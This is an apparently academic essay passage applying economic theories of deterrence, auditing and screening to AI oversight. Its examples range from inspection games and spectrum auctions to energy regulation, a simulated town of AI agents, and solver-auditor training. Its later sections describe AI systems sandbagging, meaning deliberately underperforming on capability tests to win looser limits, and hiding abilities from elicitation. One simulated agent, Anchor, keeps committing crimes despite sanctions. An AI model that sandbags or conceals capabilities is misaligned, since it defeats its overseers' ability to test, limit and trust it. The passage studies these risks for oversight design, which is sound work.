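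Graber suggests a test that the model could fail. If the model is right, then among agents that arrived at the same time with the same remaining budget, those with an assignment from a coordinator should be no quicker or more likely to attack than the others. The published record does not show who received assignments, so only OpenAI or the outside investigators could run this test. A controlled experiment could also vary what agents read about the grading, since under the model, agents who are confident that nobody will check never attack.

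## Whether agents respond to incentives as the models assume

The word "rational" covers three assumptions that can fail separately. The first is that the agent's preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, however the question is worded. The second is that it responds to expected penalties, and the third is that it correctly predicts what others will do. An agent that attacks to influence a check that nobody will make is wrong about what others will do, but an economist could still call it rational. A fixed and announced audit rate can deter an agent that is bad at predicting others, but the inspection game without commitment and Sornwanee's result about the number of debaters need all three assumptions.

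### Agents that make mistakes

Economists often model imperfect choices with a logit rule, under which the probability of a violation is 1/(1 + exp(−λ*u*)). Here *u* is the expected gain from violating, and λ measures how strongly the agent responds to it. When λ is zero, the agent violates with probability one half, whatever the value of *u*. As λ grows, the agent approaches a perfect optimizer.

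In the inspection game with a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and perfect detection, *u* is 1 − 5*q*, where *q* is the inspection rate. A rate of 20% is just enough to deter a perfect optimizer, but *u* is then zero, so a noisy agent violates half the time, whatever its λ. The table uses a λ of 2 and the earlier costs of 1 for an inspection and 10 for an undetected violation.

| Inspection rate | Expected gain from violating | Violations | Overseer's cost per case |
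|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 4.2 |
| 40% | −1 | 12% | 1.1 |
| 60% | −2 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 80% | −3 | 0.2% | 0.8 |

The inspection rate that minimizes losses is now about 60%, three times the rate that deters a perfect optimizer. Inspecting too little also increases losses much more than inspecting too much.

Noise also makes commitment less valuable. An overseer that cannot commit still faces violations in 10% of cases, because at that rate the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost, and the overseer's total cost is still 1. Commitment therefore reduces that total by about a third, compared with four fifths without noise.

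Very different populations can have the same average violation rate. A rate of 12% could mean that every agent violates in 12% of its jobs, or that about one agent in eight always violates and the rest never do. More inspections would reduce violations in the first population but might have no effect in the second.

### Firms that comply more than they should

Pollution regulators inspect rarely and fine lightly, yet most firms appear to comply. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who in 1988 proposed an explanation: regulators treat firms according to their compliance records.

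Suppose compliance costs a firm 1 a year. The regulator inspects firms in good standing one year in ten and puts violators on a watch list without fining them. Each year it inspects half the firms on the list, fines violators 1.5 and restores compliant firms to good standing. The expected fine on the list is 0.75 a year, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would never comply. But a firm that always violates ends up on the list permanently and pays an average of 0.75 a year. A firm that complies only while on the list spends about two years there for every ten in good standing, so it pays about 2 every twelve years, or 0.17 a year.

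So a rational firm may comply even when violating would cost it less over a single year. But it still violates in ten years out of twelve, so the example cannot explain a country where nearly everyone complies.

Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubt that Norwegian firms' compliance is much of a paradox. Regulators inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations seemed rare. But minor violations, which regulators treated leniently, were common, while firms that committed serious ones faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. The apparent paradox came from comparing the usual penalty with the compliance rate for offenses that carried a much larger one. As with Danish wage earners, the theory predicted behavior better with the right numbers, though Norway is only one country.

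### Certainty and severity

Studies of crime don't support Becker's prediction that doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

The best evidence on whether harsher punishment deters crime is mixed. In California, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had stood trial for a second serious offense but were convicted of a lesser one. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida hardly changed when young people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. In a national survey, young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached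 the age of adult jurisdiction, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Being caught must still have an unpleasant consequence to deter people. In an experiment Nagin describes, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. The evidence is mainly against lengthening sentences that are already long.

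If offenders respond more to the chance of arrest than to the severity of the sentence, that doesn't show they fail to weigh consequences, because a rational offender would do the same. Suppose an arrest does someone 30 units of harm through lost work and reputation, and the sentence adds another 20. Doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected harm, while doubling the sentence raises it by only 40%.

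### Fines for late parents

A penalty can also change what people believe. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. These centers had each averaged 8 late pickups a week. The average rose to about 16 while the fine was in force, and to about 19 in the four weeks after the centers dropped it. At the other four centers, the average stayed between 8 and 10.

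The popular reading is that the fine for late pickup turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that fits rational choice. The contract with parents gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents may have feared that a center would eventually exclude their child. Suppose a parent values an extra half hour at 20 shekels and thinks each late pickup carries a 5% risk of something as bad as losing 1,000 shekels. The expected cost is 50 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If the parent then takes a fine of 10 shekels as a sign that nothing worse will happen, being late is worth more than it costs. Removing the fine doesn't restore the earlier fear, so the parent keeps coming late.

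The finding surprised the economist Ariel Rubinstein enough that he wanted to telephone the managers. Gneezy and Rustichini arranged this for a follow-up at ten centers, reported in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. People who imagine such a fine in online surveys say it would make them more punctual, but they may behave differently in practice.

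Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pickups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine that grew with the delay and with the parents' income. Parents had helped to design the scheme, the town had explained how lateness affected its staff, and it could exclude children as a last resort. Any of these differences from Haifa might explain the result, and there was no control group. But on the information account, the threat of exclusion mattered most, because it kept parents from concluding that a fine was the worst that could happen.

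The Haifa result is therefore compatible with the idea that people respond to expected penalties. It shows that an overseer who introduces a small penalty may lower the penalty people expect. An AI agent that reads in its instructions that a violation costs ten credits might likewise treat the penalty as a price.

### Poachers who don't optimize

Some modelers have stopped assuming that opponents choose optimally. Tambe's group, which built the airport patrol programs, first modeled attackers as responding noisily, as in the logit rule, and then used data to estimate how much weight attackers give to patrols, rewards and penalties. The group's anti-poaching program, PAWS, uses machine learning on patrol records and terrain data to predict where rangers will find snares.

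In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers tested one of the group's models by patrolling about 450 kilometers in 27 areas over five months. They found more than three times as much snaring activity where the model had predicted more poaching. Save the Elephants' *PAWS anti-poaching AI predicts where illegal hunters will show up next* reports that in a later test in Cambodia, rangers found five times as many snares in one month as in an average month.

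These tests show that a fitted model can predict where poachers go, though extra searching may account for some of the snares found in Cambodia. They don't show that patrols reduced poaching. Records from two Ugandan parks suggest that heavier patrolling deters poachers from a given square kilometer, but that they then become more active nearby. Poachers respond to risk, and an overseer who watches only the patrolled areas will overestimate how much poaching has stopped.

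A fitted model needs a record of past behavior, and the record may stop being a good guide when the patrols change.

### What it means for an AI system to prefer something

Bergemann and colleagues give three readings of "AI preferences". On the literal reading, a system prefers whatever its training has reinforced. On the as-if reading, preferences are a compact description of stable choices and need not correspond to anything inside the system. On the normative reading, consistency is a standard that capable systems in competitive markets should come to meet, because inconsistent systems lose money. For example, a trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a cent for each swap to a preferred item, can lose three cents and end up with the item they started with.

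Bergemann and colleagues cite two experiments in support of the as-if reading. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of consistency. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes than smaller ones did, and that a utility function described their choices better.

Measured preferences can also depend on the prompt, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their own results as conditional on it. In peralice's test, adding one line to the prompt made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less often. Dependence on the prompt is a large limitation, because if every prompt creates a new set of preferences, an overseer can't use them to predict what the system will do under the next prompt, even if each set is perfectly consistent.

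### How training can imitate a calculation

A model in training can respond to penalties without weighing them. Suppose it commits a violation in 500 of 1,000 training episodes and the overseer inspects 40% of those 500. The model gains 1 in each of the 300 uninspected episodes and loses 4 in each of the 200 inspected ones. A violation therefore earns −1 on average, while compliance earns 0, so violations become rarer. If the overseer inspects only 10%, a violation earns an average of 0.5 and violations become more common. Hochberg's selection model works the same way. The outcome resembles that of Becker's calculation, but neither the model nor anyone else needs to make the calculation.

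A person can learn about a penalty by reading the law, but a model that never cheats in training never encounters the penalty for cheating, so it learns nothing from it. The evidence on the certainty and severity of punishment may not carry over to models, since a model in training has no reputation to lose. In simple forms of training, doubling a penalty and imposing it half as often changes the model by about the same amount on average, though less steadily.

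Many developers also penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting odds of violating by exp(λ*u*), where λ is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. With even starting odds, this is the logit rule. With other starting odds, the model's initial behavior can matter far more than the penalty for violating. Suppose λ is 2 and a violation lowers the model's reward by 1 on average. A model that started out violating 99% of the time would still violate 93% of the time, while one that started at 1% would fall to just over 0.1%.

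### A solver and an auditor that learn together

Agarwal and colleagues use a game between a solver and an auditor to show what happens when both learn. The solver gains from a bad answer, which represents the tendency of ordinary training to reward plausible mistakes. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, but every audit reduces its reward, and auditing a good answer reduces it further.

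The solver's gain of 1 and loss of 4 are the same as before, so the auditor still checks a quarter of the answers in equilibrium. The auditor earns 2 for a catch, loses 0.5 for each audit, and loses another 0.5 for a false alarm. If a share *p* of answers is good, an audit earns the auditor 2(1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* − 0.5 on average. This is zero when *p* is 60%, so 60% of answers are good in equilibrium. For 95% of answers to be good, the reward for a catch would have to be 19.5, because only one audit in 20 would catch a bad answer.

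Neither model calculates this equilibrium. Each moves toward whatever currently earns it more.

| Good answers | Audits | Solver moves toward | Auditor moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | worse answers | fewer audits |
| 40% | 10% | worse answers | more audits |
| 40% | 50% | better answers | more audits |
| 80% | 50% | better answers | fewer audits |

The last row leads back to the first, so training can keep circling the equilibrium without settling. Average behavior over many cycles may still be close to the equilibrium, much as Rauhut and Junker's error-free simulated players matched the theory on average, but a developer releases a model from one point in the cycle. There may also be no setting of the models' weights that produces the equilibrium.

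Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards during training. It picks one of eight reward schemes, trains both models under that scheme for a while and scores the results on separate problems. It comes to favor the schemes that have recently worked best, but keeps trying the others. The score reflects what the developer wants. In their small example, a good answer that the auditor passes scores 1, a bad answer it catches 0.5, no answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a bad answer it misses −1.

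They tried this on programming problems, using two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote a test to expose a bug or declined. The hallucination rate, which they define as the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program, fell from 62% to 29%. The best comparison run, which used fixed rewards, ended at 60%, and their figure of 52% is the relative reduction from that 60% to 29%. They trained only one run of each kind.

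Much of the improvement came from declining more often. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt the problems it would have declined, 86% of its programs were wrong, compared with 58% over all problems. So it mostly declined problems it would have gotten wrong. On a separate benchmark, it had 32% fewer hallucinations than a model trained with a simple fixed reward. But it solved fewer problems, and it declined so often that its overall value to the developer was lower. Rewarding abstention directly was worse, since a solver trained alone with such a reward declined nearly everything.

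Midway through training under one of the fixed schemes, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the rewards gave it too little reason to keep checking as correct programs became more common. Yet the solver was still wrong in about 60% of attempts. Because the auditor wrote so few tests, training had few to reward, which may have kept it from recovering. The game correctly showed that the auditor's effort could collapse, but its equilibrium would have poorly predicted where training ended up.

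### Sanctions in a simulated town

Without retraining, agents can respond to penalties only through what they read and remember. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten such agents in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, intimidate, punch and burn down buildings. All ten ran on the same Grok model, each with its own profile. In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and the town sanctioned the offender if the report was proven. In half the runs, proof was uncertain, with odds taken from Australian crime statistics. In the other half, a signed record proved every real crime that was reported.

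One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

A perfectly rational agent that wanted "Influence" would also have kept committing these crimes, because the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty. An act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. Even with the signed record, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to deter a rational agent.

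Other evidence suggests that Anchor would have ignored a larger sanction. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a penalty. When researchers in another study removed the benefits of Influence, crime was lower in three pairs of runs and higher in three. In an earlier study, agents ran out of energy and died while holding credits that would have bought more. Fines and payments work only on an agent that cares about what it stands to lose or gain, and these agents often acted as if they didn't. Anyone who offers an AI system a deal therefore has to find something it values consistently.

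The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. They committed 39 crimes in five runs without enforcement, 18 in five runs with uncertain proof, and 9 in five runs with certain proof. In the ten runs with enforcement, agents reported only about a tenth of all crimes because they had to walk to the police station to report them, so sanctions were rare. The nine were probably responding to their prompts, which told them how enforcement worked. The counts are small, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

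These nine agents behaved more like the model that starts with a strong tendency to comply than like a perfect optimizer or the plain logit rule. Crime still gained Influence on average, so an optimizer that wanted Influence would not have cut back, and a logit agent would have chosen crime more than half the time. Anchor's profile instead inclined it against complying. Averaging all ten agents would have hidden the nine agents' reduction in crime, since total crime was higher with enforcement than without it.

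The agents were also poor at predicting what others would do. In another study, a dishonest organization controlled the town's records and rejected every complaint against its own agents. The researchers expected the other organizations' agents to give up complaining. Instead, their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although crimes against them only doubled.

In other experiments, AI agents did respond to rules and rewards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Law in Silico*, in which simulated agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they perceived harsher punishments. They also cite *CoopEval*, in which contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. In a simulated market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions.

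Blocking crimes in software worked on every agent, including Anchor. In eight runs where the town's software refused every criminal action, it blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor, and no crime took place. The researchers designed this software themselves and tested only one model. But the result requires no assumption about what the agents want or how well they reason, though it does depend on the list of forbidden actions. In a run that allowed each type of crime up to a limit, the agents reached the limit on intimidation and began punching each other.

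## Getting agents to reveal what they know and can do

Software that blocks actions works regardless of what the agent wants, but somebody has to decide what to block. The right limits can depend on what the agent can do and what it wants, and often only the agent knows these things. An overseer can try to find out through what economists call screening, which means offering the agent several sets of terms and seeing which one it picks.

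### A regulator and two kinds of firm

Suppose a regulator needs a job done. The job costs a low-cost firm 80 and a high-cost firm 100, and the regulator thinks both kinds are equally likely. The regulator can see what a firm spends but cannot tell necessary spending from waste. Waste, such as spare staff and fancy offices, is worth only a quarter of its cost to the firm's managers.

With a single fixed price, the regulator must pay 100 to be sure of getting the job done, and a low-cost firm makes a profit of 20. If the regulator instead reimburses spending up to 100, it still pays 100, because a low-cost firm will waste the extra 20, which is worth 5 to its managers.

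The regulator does better by letting the firm choose between reimbursement and a fixed price of 85. A low-cost firm gains 5 from the fixed price, the same as it gains from waste, so adding a penny is enough to make it choose the fixed price. A high-cost firm would lose 15 on the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement. The regulator pays about 92.5 on average, and the firm's choice reveals its cost.

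The regulator could get the same result by asking the firm its cost and promising to apply the terms that a firm with that cost would have chosen. The revelation principle generalizes this. If a mechanism produces some outcome in equilibrium, another mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking agents for their private information and making honesty their best choice. The new mechanism uses each agent's report to act as that agent would have acted under the old one. If an agent could gain by lying, it could also have gained under the old mechanism by acting like someone else, so the old outcome would not have been an equilibrium. A theorist looking for the best mechanism can therefore ignore mechanisms in which agents lie.

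The regulator still has to pay the low-cost firm 5 more than its cost to get it to be honest, which economists call an information rent. The regulator also needs to know what kinds of firm exist, even though it doesn't know which kind it faces. A firm with a cost of 110 would refuse both options, and the job wouldn't get done. If managers valued waste at half its cost, a low-cost firm would gain 10 by posing as a high-cost one. It would then turn down 85, and the regulator would again pay 100 every time.

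### When the regulator uses the answer later

A firm that takes the fixed price reveals that its cost is 80. If the regulator sets new terms every year, it will want to offer that firm only 80 from then on. Agents who expect this have a reason to hide what they can do, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose the relationship lasts two years. A low-cost firm that poses as a high-cost one enjoys waste worth 5 each year. To get an honest choice, the regulator must offer 90 in the first year, since the firm will earn nothing in the second. The regulator pays 170 over the two years, the same as paying 85 twice, so the ratchet effect changes only the timing of the payments.

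Over five years, however, the first-year price would have to be 105. A high-cost firm would then accept it too, earn 5 and refuse to continue, so the regulator could no longer infer a firm's cost from its choice. A regulator that could commit to paying 85 every year would avoid this problem.

### How the American spectrum auctions came about

Auctions also draw out private information, because bidders know better than the seller what the goods are worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. Bidders' own bids affect whether they win but not the price they pay, so those who know what the item is worth to them do best to bid exactly that.

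New Zealand sold radio spectrum through second-price auctions in the early 1990s, with no minimum price. Klemperer (2002) reports in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that one winner bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe a student who won the license for a small-town television station with a bid of $5 and paid nothing because nobody else had bid. In theory, this type of auction leads people to bid honestly, but high revenue also requires a strong rival or a minimum price.

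The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began its own auctions in 1994, with economists advising both the agency and the bidders. It offered many licenses at once over a series of rounds. After every round, bidders saw each other's bids and could raise their own or switch to other licenses. The auction ended when nobody made a new bid. Seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 allocated several thousand licenses and raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected.

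Newspapers called the auction a triumph for game theory, and theory did identify the main design choices. Open bids let bidders learn from each other, so they have less reason to fear the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner to be whoever overestimated the value most. Open bids also make it easier to collude, and theory did not establish which effect was larger. Selling licenses at the same time helped companies that wanted neighboring areas. Whether to allow bids on whole packages depended on how much more the licenses were worth together than separately, which nobody knew. As Alexandrova and Northcott point out, no model came close to representing the whole auction, whose rules ran to more than 130 pages.

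Some of those rules came from thinking about how bidders might misbehave. For example, a bidder who stayed inactive in early rounds could bid on less later. LSE's *Learning from each other* (2023) explains that such a rule stops a company from hiding its demand and then bidding heavily at the end.

Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology, tested the rules in the laboratory. In one type of auction, people stayed in just to drive up a rival's price, and did so more when they could tell that the rival was still bidding. Hearing a key click in the same room could be enough to tell them. The effect of each rule depended on the other rules and on the software, so Plott's team had to test them together. Students took part in mock auctions on the FCC's software, then were paid to try to derail it. The team also ran the results through a separate program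 to check the FCC's calculations.

These laboratory auctions also helped researchers judge whether the real auction was efficient. Outsiders cannot observe what a license is worth to a real bidder, so they cannot check directly whether the right company won. In the laboratory, the experimenters assigned the values themselves, so they knew that the final prices were efficient. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes how researchers compared the path of prices in the real auction with the paths in these experiments. The paths were very similar, which is indirect evidence that the real auction was efficient too.

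*Building economic machines* (Guala 2001) calls the FCC auctions one of the few widely acclaimed cases of economic engineering. *Connecting economic models to the real world* (Alexandrova 2006) questions whether economic models identify causes with stable effects. Alexandrova and Northcott later argue that the FCC's designers could not rely on such effects, and could not have chosen a design by judging whether a model was credible, as Sugden proposes. On this account, the auctions' success supports the tested package of rules and software much more than any single theorem. The participants disagree about who deserves the credit, and theorists and experimenters both had reputations to protect. But the theorists' own account leaves many of the decisions to judgment, and the experiments explain why those judgments were reasonable.

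### Collusion and missing bidders

The FCC's rules did not prevent all strategic bidding. In a later American auction, U.S. West wanted a rival, McLeod, to stop bidding for license number 378. It bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licenses elsewhere that McLeod had expected to win, using the last three digits to identify the license it wanted, and McLeod stopped bidding for that license. According to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith noted that strategic bidding that surprised the FCC had already appeared many times in laboratory experiments.

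Klemperer argues that most of auction theory is "of second-order importance for practical auction design". Theorists usually assume a fixed number of bidders who do not cooperate, then study subtler matters such as the bidders' attitude to risk. In practice, Klemperer says, the seller mostly needs to prevent collusion and attract enough bidders.

A 1999 German auction of ten spectrum blocks shows how little communication collusion requires. Each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Since 18.18 plus 10% is about 20, Mannesmann's only serious rival read the bids as an offer to split the blocks at 20 million per megahertz. The auction ended after two rounds.

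In 2000, Britain and Germany sold licenses for third-generation mobile phones for more than 600 euros per inhabitant, while Switzerland raised only 20. Weaker companies doubted that they could win the Swiss auction, and the government let bidders join forces at the last minute, so in the final week the number of bidders fell from nine to four, the same as the number of licenses. Each then paid little more than a very low minimum price. Fading enthusiasm for the technology during the year explains part of the difference between countries, but the Dutch auction, held between the British and German ones, raised only 170 euros per inhabitant.

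The Dutch case was also a failure of commitment. Six companies were competing for five licenses when one of them, Telfort, threatened to sue another, Versatel, if it kept bidding. The government did nothing, and Versatel withdrew. Excluding Telfort would also have ended the auction, by leaving five companies for five licenses, and a fine large enough to deter Telfort might have run to hundreds of millions of euros. Klemperer concludes that bidders may not believe a threat of punishment when the auction will end as soon as one more bidder leaves.

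Klemperer, who has advised the British government on auctions, suggests holding open bidding until two companies remain and then asking each for a sealed final offer. Weaker companies then have some chance of winning and so more reason to enter, and the finalists can break any secret deal without fear of retaliation.

### Britain's menus for energy networks

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, decides how much gas and electricity network companies may charge. It needs forecasts of their costs, which the companies have a reason to exaggerate. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole had shown that a regulator should offer a menu much like the one in the two-firm example. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2008) traces how Ofgem adapted the idea from 2004 onward, eventually as the Information Quality Incentive.

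Under this scheme, Ofgem made its own estimate of a company's costs, and the company submitted a forecast. A lower forecast gave the company a larger share of any savings and of any overspending. Ofgem also set an extra payment that fell as the forecast rose, so that a company did best by forecasting what it expected to spend. The table uses the terms for transmission companies from 2013, with Ofgem's estimate at 100.

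| Actual spending | Reward after forecasting 100 | Reward after forecasting 110 | Reward after forecasting 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 |

In every row, an accurate forecast pays best, so the scheme is incentive compatible. But a company that forecasts 110 and spends 100 loses only 0.12 by misforecasting. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives a starker example from gas distribution, where a company that forecasts £105 million and spends £85 million receives only £0.3 million less than if its forecast had been accurate.

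An incentive this weak depends heavily on the forecast not influencing the regulator's own estimate. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 110, and Ofgem raises its estimate from 100 to 101 as a result. On the terms in the table, the company ends up about 0.4 better off than if it had told the truth. Ofgem recognized that companies' forecasts might influence the scheme.

*Optimal sliding scale regulation*, which fitted a related model to data on electricity distribution in England and Wales, had predicted significant gains over a simple price cap. In practice, spending forecasts for the period that began in 2013 (2015 for electricity distribution) were too high. By 2018, Ofgem found that they exceeded what companies expected to have spent by the end of the period by 22% in gas distribution, 20% in electricity transmission, 10% in electricity distribution and 3% in gas transmission.

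Ofgem acknowledged that companies might have become more efficient as well as exaggerating their forecasts. Utility Week reported that gas distributors had also saved money because winters were mild and replacing iron pipes cost less than estimated. An honest forecast can be wrong for such reasons, but it should include the savings a company already expects, so errors in the same direction across all four sectors are at least suspicious. These errors don't refute the theory of menus, because the reward for accuracy was so small that almost any other reason to exaggerate would have outweighed it.

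Ofgem considered strengthening the scheme. In its example, forecasting £105 million and then spending £85 million would have cost a company £2 million. But small differences from Ofgem's own estimate could have led to severe penalties. Ofgem also looked at a design from the water regulator, Ofwat, that rewards low forecasts. It asked whether companies would submit low forecasts if the regulator might use them to set lower allowances, a problem known as the ratchet effect.

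Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2018) proposed dropping the menu. Under the replacement, a company's share of savings depends on how well Ofgem can independently justify the cost estimate. For example, if Ofgem can do this for 60% of planned costs, and the company keeps half of the savings on those costs and none on the rest, its overall share is 30%. Oxera (2021) reported shares of 15% to 50% for electricity distributors, most of which previously had shares of 53% to 58%. Ofgem now relies less on companies' choices to reveal their costs and more on what it can check.

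A separate Business Plan Incentive rewards good plans and penalizes poor ones. Companies complained that its criteria were subjective. Northern Gas Networks said the incentive could encourage caution, because Ofgem might penalize an ambitious proposal it rejected, while a modest one would bring neither penalty nor reward. SP Energy Networks told Utility Week that the old menu had flaws but was better than the alternative. After the first decisions, the former Ofgem partner Maxine Frerk still could not tell why Ofgem had rewarded some companies and penalized others, according to Utility Week's *RIIO2 business plan incentive ‘remains a mystery’*. An incentive that companies cannot predict is unlikely to guide them well. Ofgem nevertheless kept it for the next round of price controls (Oxera, 2025).

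### A test that an AI system can fail on purpose

AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model to decide what to let it do. If a high score leads to tighter restrictions, a capable model may have a reason to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues treat the test score as a report in a mechanism and the resulting permissions as the terms.

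Their framework changes the standard theory in two ways. First, the agent acts after it reports, so the mechanism must make it both honest and obedient, which includes deterring it from pretending to be weak and then breaking the rules for weak agents. Second, the agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one, just as a good chess player can lose on purpose but a beginner cannot choose to beat a master. They prove that the revelation principle still holds, as long as agent A can pass as agent C whenever A can pass as agent B and B can pass as C.

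In the sandbagging example, an AI system chooses an action to suit a situation that only it can observe. The action could be, for instance, how much of a budget to spend. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer's loss is the square of the gap between that amount and what the system spends. The system prefers to spend *b* more than the right amount, where *b* is its bias. It can spend at most *c*, its capability, and the developer can also set a limit.

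A limit *k* matters only when the system would like to exceed it, which happens when the right amount is above *k* − *b*. In those cases, the right amount averages (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. The best limit equals that average, so *k* = 1 − *b*. If the system can't spend that much, its capability is the effective limit.

Suppose a weaker system has capability 0.8 and bias 0.1, while a stronger one has capability 1 and bias 0.4. The ideal limits are 0.8 for the weaker system and 0.6 for the stronger one. But the stronger system always prefers a looser limit, so it deliberately scores 0.8 on the test and gets the limit meant for the weaker one. If the two systems are equally likely, the developer's average losses are as follows.

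| Developer's approach | Limit on weaker system | Limit on stronger system | Average loss, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which system it has | 0.8 | 0.6 | 42 |
| Believes the test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 49 |
| Sets one limit without testing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 47 |

A developer that trusts the test result does worse than one that never runs the test. To remove the stronger system's reason to hide its capability, the developer would have to give it at least as loose a limit as the weaker system. The best way to do that is to give both the same limit, so the test adds nothing. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds whenever bias rises with capability.

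If the weaker system instead has a bias of 0.4 and the stronger one 0.1, the ideal limits become 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.9 for the stronger one. The stronger system gains by showing what it can do, and the weaker one cannot pass the test for the looser limit. The developer does as well as if it knew which system it had, and testing reduces its average loss from 47 to 42. If bias is highest at middling capability, the best policy sets a shared limit for some systems and a looser one for those that pass the hardest tests.

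Bergemann and colleagues compare their economic model with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which could encourage sandbagging because they demand more safeguards for more capable models. The frameworks also guard against people misusing capable models, which the sandbagging example leaves out. Stricter rules for stronger models may therefore be sensible even where they encourage sandbagging.

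### What could change the result

In the example, the developer can offer the system only a limit. Suppose the developer could also reward the stronger system for showing its full capability. On the system's own scale, which also measures losses in squares, a limit of 0.8 is worth about 0.1 more than a limit of 0.6. A reward slightly larger than that difference would make the system reveal its capability and accept the tighter limit. The weaker system could not claim the reward, because it cannot pass the test. The developer would then do as well as with full knowledge, even though bias rises with capability. So the conclusion that testing adds nothing depends on the developer having no such reward to offer. In practice, a developer can reward a model during training, but the reward may also change the model's goals. It is less clear what the developer could offer after training.

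The case in which testing works well depends on systems being unable to fake a capability. A system that has seen the answers, or has found a fault in the grading, can score above its real ability. If the weaker, more biased system in that case cheats to reach the limit of 0.9, the average loss rises from 42 to 48, which is slightly worse than with no test. Developers therefore need tests that are hard both to cheat on and to fail on purpose.

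The model also assumes that the developer sets the limits once and sticks to them. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out that the model does not cover how an agent's reports and behavior today change the rules it will face tomorrow. If those rules can change, the ratchet effect could undermine testing even when stronger systems are less biased. A system that would earn a looser limit by showing an ability might still hide that ability if it expected the developer to train it away later.

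An AI system might sandbag because it understands the consequences of its score, or because training has favored systems that happen to score low on certain tests. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of their knowledge. They also cite work by Jang and colleagues (2026), in which models resisted training meant to bring out a hidden ability. The models did this by avoiding attempts that would have revealed the ability. These experiments make it plausible that models can hide what they can do, but they don't show whether more capable models are more biased.

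A developer could study this by giving models of different ability tasks where the models know what the user wants, and measuring how far each one departs from it. Newer models often differ in safety training as well as capability, so comparing generations would mix the two effects. Comparing models of several sizes that had the same training would separate them better. The measurements should also come from real use where possible, because a model that recognizes a test may look less biased than it is.

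Another experiment would give a model the same test several times while varying what it reads about the consequences of a high score. If it scores lower only when a high score means tighter limits, it is probably hiding some of its ability. That alone would not prove bias. In the economic model of Bergemann and colleagues, even a system that wants exactly what the developer wants prefers a looser limit, because a tight one sometimes stops it from doing the right thing.

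## Whether the auditor can be trusted to report honestly

Most overseers rely on others for some of their checks. Shareholders rely on accountants, pollution regulators on engineers who take samples, and an AI developer may rely on an outside laboratory or a second AI system that monitors the first. Economists add this third party to their models and call it a supervisor. It sees more than the principal, the overseer who relies on it, but may have reasons to misreport what it sees.

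### What silence is worth

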